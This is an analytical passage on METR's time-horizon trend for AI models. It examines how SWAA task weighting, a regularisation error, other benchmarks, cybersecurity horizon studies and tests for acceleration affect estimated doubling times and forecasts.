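SWAA supplies 66 of the 170 tasks in METR's original suite, or 39%, but it has a smaller share of the weight in the fit. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so the whole family has a weight of √n. If SWAA's five families are of equal size, each has 13.2 tasks and a weight of 3.6, for a total of 18. The 97 HCAST tasks are in 46 much smaller families, with a total weight of about 67. The seven RE-Bench problems add 7 if each is its own family. SWAA's share is therefore 18 out of 92, or about 20%.

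Weighting each task by 1/n would make every family count equally and reduce SWAA's share to 5 families out of 58. The table gives SWAA's share under each weighting rule, including for the revised suite, which METR says has about 80 families.

| Weight of each task | TH1 (170 tasks) | TH1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 39% | 29% |
| 1/√n (METR's rule) | 20% | 14% |
| 1/n | 9% | 6% |

The families aren't equal in size, but this has little effect on SWAA's share under METR's rule. METR says each family has between 1 and 20 tasks. Within that limit, the share stays between 18% and 23% however the original tasks are grouped.

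### Why the early horizons hardly respond

Switching from equal weights to 1/n cuts SWAA's share of the total weight by more than three quarters, but the early horizons change far less. The success curve already predicts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail the longer tasks, so giving those failures more weight hardly changes the curve.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Put all the SWAA results at five seconds and all the others at 30 minutes, and fix the slope at 0.6 per doubling. The best-fitting horizon is then the one that satisfies

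s(S − p_S) + (1 − s)(L − p_L) = 0

Here s is SWAA's share of the weight, S and L are the model's scores on the short and long tasks, and p_S and p_L are the scores the curve predicts. The table's last row shows how the changes in the three early horizons would affect the 207-day doubling time if every later horizon stayed the same.

| | Equal weights | 1/√n | 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.0 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
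| GPT-3 | 9.4 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 6.8 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 seconds | 38 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Doubling time | 211 days | 207 days | 201 days |

GPT-3.5's horizon falls between the task lengths of the two suites. It moves the most of the three but has the least leverage on the trend. The table probably exaggerates this movement, because METR fits a separate slope for each model. That lets the curve match both groups of results exactly, which puts GPT-3.5's horizon at 50 seconds whatever the weights are.

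Weighting therefore can't correct an error in the SWAA tasks. If their human times are too short, the early horizons are too short under all three rules.

### METR's tests of its own choices

Kwa and colleagues tested ten combinations of settings, turning the family weighting on or off and varying the strength of regularisation, which penalises steep success curves. They concluded that the trend isn't sensitive to either choice. Fitting the trend line by ordinary least squares or by weighted least squares, which can give some horizons more influence than others, also made little difference.

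They tried several other changes:

- weighting tasks by 1/n
- adjusting the mix of task lengths, which is normally close to log-uniform, meaning that each doubling of human time contains about as many tasks as the next
- using only baseliners whose ability they were very confident in
- using the best or the worst human time for each task instead of the average, on tasks with at least two baselines
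- removing RE-Bench
- plotting models by estimated training date instead of release date

Kwa and colleagues describe the results as largely robust to these changes, but they don't report a doubling time for each one. They ran the checks on a slightly earlier version of the analysis, with somewhat different human baselines and different rules for what counted as a success. They list the tests of equal weighting and of random noise in the human times among these earlier checks, but both also appear in the main sensitivity chart, so it is unclear whether any of these tests used the final data.

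In another test, Kwa and colleagues gave models partial credit on tasks with continuous scores instead of counting each attempt as a success or a failure. This affected only one end of the trend, because every SWAA task is pass or fail. The horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly doubled, to almost two hours. They think the resulting trend is probably too steep, because longer tasks are more likely to have continuous scores.

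In METR's March 2026 study of modelling assumptions, removing the family weighting and dropping SWAA each changed later models' horizons by less than 10%. These results don't directly cover the three early models, but even if the horizons of all twelve record-setting models from GPT-2 to o3 were off by 10%, in the directions that would most affect the doubling time, it would change by only about eight days.

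The 10% limit also helps explain why the trend is faster without SWAA, with a doubling time of 172 days compared with about 190 in the refit that starts with GPT-4. If removing SWAA lowers the horizons of the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by less than 10%, it accounts for less than half of that gap, and most of the rest must come from the choice of models. The comparison isn't exact, because METR found the limit with the revised suite.

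### The regularisation error

METR corrected a mistake in its success-curve fit on 3 March 2026. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood alone, its program had maximised

C × Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)] − β²

with C set to 10. The β² term penalises steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The shallow curves exaggerated growth because they lowered the estimated horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. A shallow curve predicts too many successes on long tasks for GPT-2, so the fit lowers its horizon to compensate. For a strong model, the curve predicts too many failures on short tasks, and the fit raises the horizon.

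METR doesn't report corrected values for the three early models or a new doubling time, but the simplified calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the penalty had made their slopes a tenth too shallow, removing it would raise GPT-2's horizon from 2.9 to 3.2 seconds, GPT-3's from 8.4 to 8.6 and GPT-3.5's from 38 to 42. If o3's horizon were also lowered by 20%, the largest change METR found for recent models, the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 211.

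The original sensitivity test had nearly checked for this mistake. Kwa and colleagues varied the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 0.2. If this number is 1/C, as is usual, METR's own setting was 0.1, so the weakest penalty tested was a tenth as strong.

### Other ways to draw the curve

After finding the mistake, METR tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another gave all models the same slope. Others, such as a rolling average of success rates, made no assumption about the shape of the curve.

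METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results for that family. Using one slope for all models gave the best predictions, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. A shared slope would change the early trend little. In the simplified calculation, it lowers GPT-3.5's horizon from 50 seconds to 38, which shortens the doubling time by a day or two. It also lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over eight.

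Noise in the human times also matters mainly for the newest models. METR estimated its effect with SIMEX, a method that adds noise to the data, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. The correction was not substantial for models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by roughly 25% to 40%. METR warns that this result is very uncertain. METR added no noise to the SWAA times, which it treated as exact.

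### Other benchmarks mostly start too late

Using different tasks altogether would be a stronger test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applies a similar success curve to nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, contest maths, competitive programming and operating a computer through its screen. METR needed only published scores and some estimate of how long the questions take people, so it didn't have to rerun any models.

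On maths, science and programming benchmarks, recent models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons doubled every two to six months. This suggests that the fast recent growth isn't limited to METR's tasks. But outside METR's tasks, the study names no language model from before 2023, so it offers no second estimate for GPT-2 or GPT-3. METR suggests that old image-recognition benchmarks such as ImageNet could extend the record further back, but these would measure a different kind of system.

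The study provides another check on weighting. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. When it tried this shortcut on its own suite, the results were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two. METR attributes most of the difference to the family weighting, which the shortcut ignores. If the horizons of all twelve record-setting models were off by 25%, in the directions that would change the doubling time most, it would be 192 or 224 days, both well inside METR's 95% interval.

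METR also warns that the trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed distribution of task lengths. Few of these benchmarks have carefully timed human attempts, so a different doubling time on one of them may come from poor estimates of how long its tasks take humans.

### A second set of seconds-long tasks

Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to computer security in a self-funded project, reported in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025). Like METR, he needed very short tasks to test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. One set, CyBashBench, has 200 tasks that take an expert between 1 and 30 seconds. Most ask for a terminal command or a missing part of one, and some are multiple choice with four options. He added 162 command-writing tasks that take from 4 seconds to 4 minutes, and three sets of security competition problems that take up to 25 hours.

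The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models in mid-2025 had a horizon of about six minutes. Peters's result therefore supports exponential growth over the whole period, at a somewhat faster rate than METR found.

It is weaker evidence on whether METR placed GPT-2 correctly. Peters shows the early horizons only on a chart, but his trend line allows a rough estimate. Counting back from six minutes in June 2025 at five months per doubling gives about 0.03 seconds for GPT-2, some 70 times shorter than METR's estimate. The line's R² of 0.94 implies that the points typically lie a little over one doubling from it, so his actual estimate for GPT-2 could easily be two or three times longer or shorter. Either way, it would be well below the shortest task in the set, and too short for his data to determine.

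The human times are also less reliable than METR's. Peters did some of the CyBashBench tasks by hand and estimated the rest from those. For the longer tasks he used AI-assisted estimates, except for one set of competition problems, where he mostly used the time of the first team to solve each one. Peters agreed in a discussion of the study that the speed of these elite teams could explain much of why his best models had such short horizons. If the human times for long tasks are too short, growth looks slower than it was, which is the reverse of the possible error in SWAA. If the later horizons should all be ten times longer, his doubling time would fall from five months to about four.

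Understating how long people need for the short tasks would have the opposite effect. If they really needed four times as long, and the early horizons rose by the same factor, the doubling time would be about six months. The trend has no model between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so the line mostly connects two groups of models.

Peters also dates models differently from METR. METR dates a model by its first public announcement, which for GPT-2 was February 2019. Peters used November 2019, when the largest version came out. Using the November date in METR's data would shorten the doubling time from 207 days to about 192, a larger effect than any of the changes in weighting has.

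### A slower trend with professional timing

Peters (2025) acknowledged in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* that the time estimates were weak, and planned to pay a security professional for better ones. He had run each model only once on each task, and planned to increase this to three to five runs.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study of the same field that did involve professionals. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. Counting back from three hours in February 2026 at 9.8 months per doubling gives GPT-2 a horizon of roughly 30 seconds, or nearly a minute if its release is dated to November 2019.

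The table shows what METR's doubling time would be if GPT-2 had the horizon implied by each security study and nothing else changed.

| Source of GPT-2's horizon | GPT-2's horizon | Doubling time in that study | METR's doubling time with this horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2.4 seconds | 207 days | 207 days |
| Peters | about 0.03 seconds | about 5 months | about 153 days |
| Lyptus Research | about 30 seconds | 9.8 months | about 260 days |

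Both substitutions move METR's doubling time outside its 95% interval. They also test Thomas Kwa's judgement that GPT-2's and GPT-3's horizons were unlikely to be ten times longer or shorter on another benchmark. For GPT-2, both studies imply a difference of more than ten times, one longer and the other shorter.

Neither result shows that METR's figure is wrong. Both values come from extending a trend line rather than from GPT-2's own results, and a model trained mostly on ordinary web text may be unusually bad at terminal commands. The Lyptus study may also reuse some of Peters's short tasks. If so, the two studies aren't independent, and the thousandfold difference between their values would have to come largely from how the researchers timed people, scored the models and fitted the trend. Both studies show exponential growth, but neither confirms that GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds.

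## What do the early points say about acceleration and forecasts?

On METR's revised suite, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole series. The trend appears to accelerate because the horizon grew more slowly across the three early models. Without them, the series would begin with GPT-4, leaving only about a year of models, from March 2023 to early 2024, to estimate an earlier rate from.

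There are three ways to read the plot:

- A single exponential: the horizon has grown at one rate since 2019, and recent models lie above the line because of noise or a favourable set of tasks.
- A change of rate: growth was exponential throughout, but it became faster around 2024.
- Steady acceleration: the doubling time has been shrinking all along.

### What each reading needs from the early models

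Refitting the trend line to METR's twelve original record-setting models, with a bend at the end of April 2024, shows how much the bend depends on the early horizons. As before, the refitted figures are not METR's own. The last column shows how much the bend reduces the sum of squared distances between the models and the line.

| Horizons of the three early models | Doubling time before the bend | Doubling time after | Reduction in squared distances |
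|---|---|---|---|
| METR's estimates | about 230 days | about 125 days | 45% |
| Four times longer | about 320 days | about 125 days | 83% |
| Four times shorter | about 180 days | about 125 days | 9% |

A bend always improves the fit, because it adds two adjustable numbers, the date of the bend and the slope after it. With twelve points, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common score that penalises extra parameters, favours a bend only if it reduces the squared distances by at least a third. METR's estimates pass this test by a modest margin. If people need longer for the SWAA tasks than METR recorded, the early horizons are too short and the true bend is sharper than the plotted one. If the early horizons are four times too long, a straight line describes the data better.

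A single exponential at the recent rate is hard to defend, because extending the 131-day doubling time back to GPT-2 implies a horizon of about 0.03 seconds for that model. A single exponential at the long-run rate needs no change to the early horizons, but the recent models would then have to be above the line by chance.

Steady acceleration would mean a shorter doubling time in each successive interval. METR's estimates give doubling times of about 250 days between GPT-2 and GPT-3, 320 between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and 145 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using GPT-4's revised horizon. If GPT-2's horizon were 4 seconds instead of 2.4, the first doubling time would be roughly 410 days, and the doubling time would then shorten in each interval. But correcting for lucky guesses lowers GPT-2's horizon, which makes the earliest growth look faster.

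The next interval doesn't fit the pattern either. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes on the revised suite. That is less than double the 3.5 minutes of GPT-4, which was released fourteen months earlier. The error bars on these horizons are wide enough that the underlying trend could still be a smooth curve.

### What a close exponential fit can show

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential because it fits closely, with an R² of at least 0.96. R² is the share of the variation in the log horizons that the line accounts for. They decided against curves with more parameters because they thought these would be more likely to fit the noise in twelve points than to predict well. A double exponential, for example, can always fit at least as well as an exponential, because it includes the exponential as a special case.

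A curve that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first. METR warns on its results page that if such a curve is fitted to the early part alone, small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

These are good reasons to distrust complicated curves, but they aren't evidence against a change in the growth rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) challenges the inference from a high R², which it gives as 0.98, to exponential growth. Suppose the horizon doubled every 230 days until March 2024 and every 109 days after that, with no noise. A single straight line fitted to the horizons at the twelve models' release dates would have a doubling time of 197 days and an R² of 0.98, even though the growth rate had more than doubled.

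Kwa and colleagues found one sign of faster growth. OpenAI's o3 lies above the long-run trend with p = 0.006, so a model would rarely be this far from the line by chance if the trend had not changed. In the refit, o3's horizon is nearly twice what the line predicts for its date.

The evidence would be weaker if o3 had been picked because it stood out, since the chance that at least one of twelve models has a p-value that low is about 7%. But o3 may have been picked because it was the newest model, in which case this correction doesn't apply. Either way, one high point could be a single jump rather than a faster rate.

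### Tests for a change of rate

Kwa and colleagues called for a hypothesis test of whether the slope changed in 2024. If the fast growth continued, they also wanted a change-point analysis, which estimates where a trend breaks and tests whether the break is larger than noise would produce.

The most thorough comparison since then is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fits eight curves to each of four measures of AI ability, including METR's TH1.1 horizons. It fits each curve to models released up to a certain date, scores how well the curve predicts the next six months, and repeats the process as more models are added.

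On three of the four measures, including METR's, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, such as o1, work through a problem at length before answering. They started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

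This is good evidence of a speed-up, and it doesn't depend on SWAA because Epoch AI measured the speed-up against a trend that starts in 2023. But it can't show whether the slower growth before reasoning models continued the rate of 2019–2022. Several accelerating curves also predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI says its ranking of the curves isn't a formal statistical test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a similar break without using data on how long tasks take humans. Its index of ability rose by 0.352 per year before April 2024 and by 0.689 per year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. That is just below the paper's twofold threshold for detecting acceleration.

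An informal analysis on the LessWrong forum, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, does include the early points. A line with one bend had a better BIC than a straight line through METR's record-setting models. The author then refit the bent line several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median date of the bend was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between February and May of that year, but 5% were at or before the start of 2023.

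A commenter experienced with such fits warned that the position of a bend is often unstable. Another thought BIC was an arbitrary way to choose between descriptions and suggested assigning explicit odds to each, then updating them with the data. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, also on LessWrong, used a different penalty for extra parameters and again favored a bend in March 2024 over both a straight line and a smoothly accelerating curve.

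Both dates come before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. If the dates are right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation.

The flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes is unlikely to have created the bend. Fithian and Drew Nguyen calculated ability scores without converting them to minutes, and those scores follow METR's horizons almost exactly.

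Newer evidence suggests that growth may have sped up again. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also left out of the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. A second speed-up would fit steady acceleration better than a single change in 2024, but the evidence for it comes from one company and uses a different measure.

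### Moss's comparison of growth shapes

Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the Bayesian reanalysis on LessWrong, jointly fits task difficulty, model ability and the growth of ability over time. Moss tried four shapes for that growth. If ability grows linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve approaches a ceiling.

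On the TH1.1 data, the four fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, and their average prediction errors were nearly identical. The linear version has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The dates when the 50% horizon would reach two thresholds differ much more:

| Shape | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
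|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold. Moss says all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

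A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 and that some of these shapes probably wouldn't fit the earlier trend. A curve that bends sharply upward after 2023 implies very slow growth before then, so the data from early models limit how sharply it can bend. The researcher guessed that the linear shape and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best.

Moss then joined the TH1 and TH1.1 data and refitted all four. Their scores differed by only about three points, so even the full series didn't show which was best. The older models did produce a visible kink that a single smooth curve didn't fit well. Moss didn't fit a line with a bend, because each fit took a long time to run. The comparison therefore leaves out the shape that did best in the informal tests, and the tie among the other four is little evidence for or against it.

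Moss also questioned whether points from so long ago belong in a forecast. If the horizon's growth rate changed in 2024, the earlier rate doesn't measure its current growth. The early points are still useful as a warning that the rate can change.

The rest of the exchange was about METR's 80% horizons, which Moss argued were about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the harder ones lower the success rate. METR's researcher answered that the standard fit already reflects much of this variation, since it includes every task at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss withdrew the description of what METR's method computes but didn't adopt METR's figures. Moss calculated that the disagreement moves forecasts by one or two years, because it changes the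 level of the trend but not its slope.

### Choosing a rate for a forecast

The recent rate is the natural choice for forecasts if the conditions that produced it still hold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a doubling time of 131 days rather than 196 because the shorter one better reflects the period in which people have applied frontier AI to research. The evidence for a faster rate has also improved. In the original paper, the 2024–2025 trend was based on only seven frontier models, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it. METR has since used a larger suite of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days from 2024 onwards, and other measures from Epoch AI suggest that the speed-up isn't limited to METR's tasks.

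But the acceleration may be temporary. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act over many steps could have provided a one-time boost through easy improvements. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program scores the results. Companies could expand it quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but expanding it becomes harder as its share grows. METR's review of Anthropic found no sign of a major obstacle in the following twelve months, although METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

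A temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, and growth then returned to the old rate, they would remain about 11 times longer than without the speed-up.

Forecasts usually depend more on the growth rate chosen than on the exact starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon and a doubling time of 218 days. Halving the starting horizon delays the forecast arrival of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

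The same arithmetic can start from 16 hours, the longest horizon that TH1.1 can measure reliably. From there, a working month (167 hours) is about 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of twelve such months is about 7.0.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to one working month | From 16 hours to one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (original series, 2019–2025) | 1.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 131 days (TH1.1, since 2023) | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
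| 89 days (TH1.1, since 2024) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

This calculation only shows what would follow if the chosen rate continued unchanged and the starting point were exactly 16 hours. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the 131-day rate, a one-month time horizon would be 1.5 years away starting from the low end and 0.6 years away starting from the high end. For a threshold this close, uncertainty about the latest model matters nearly as much as the choice between the long-run and recent rates. The choice of rate matters more for the longer threshold.

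A one-month horizon on METR's tasks also wouldn't mean that AI could do half of all month-long projects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than the benchmark. He writes that the length of task AI could handle with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.
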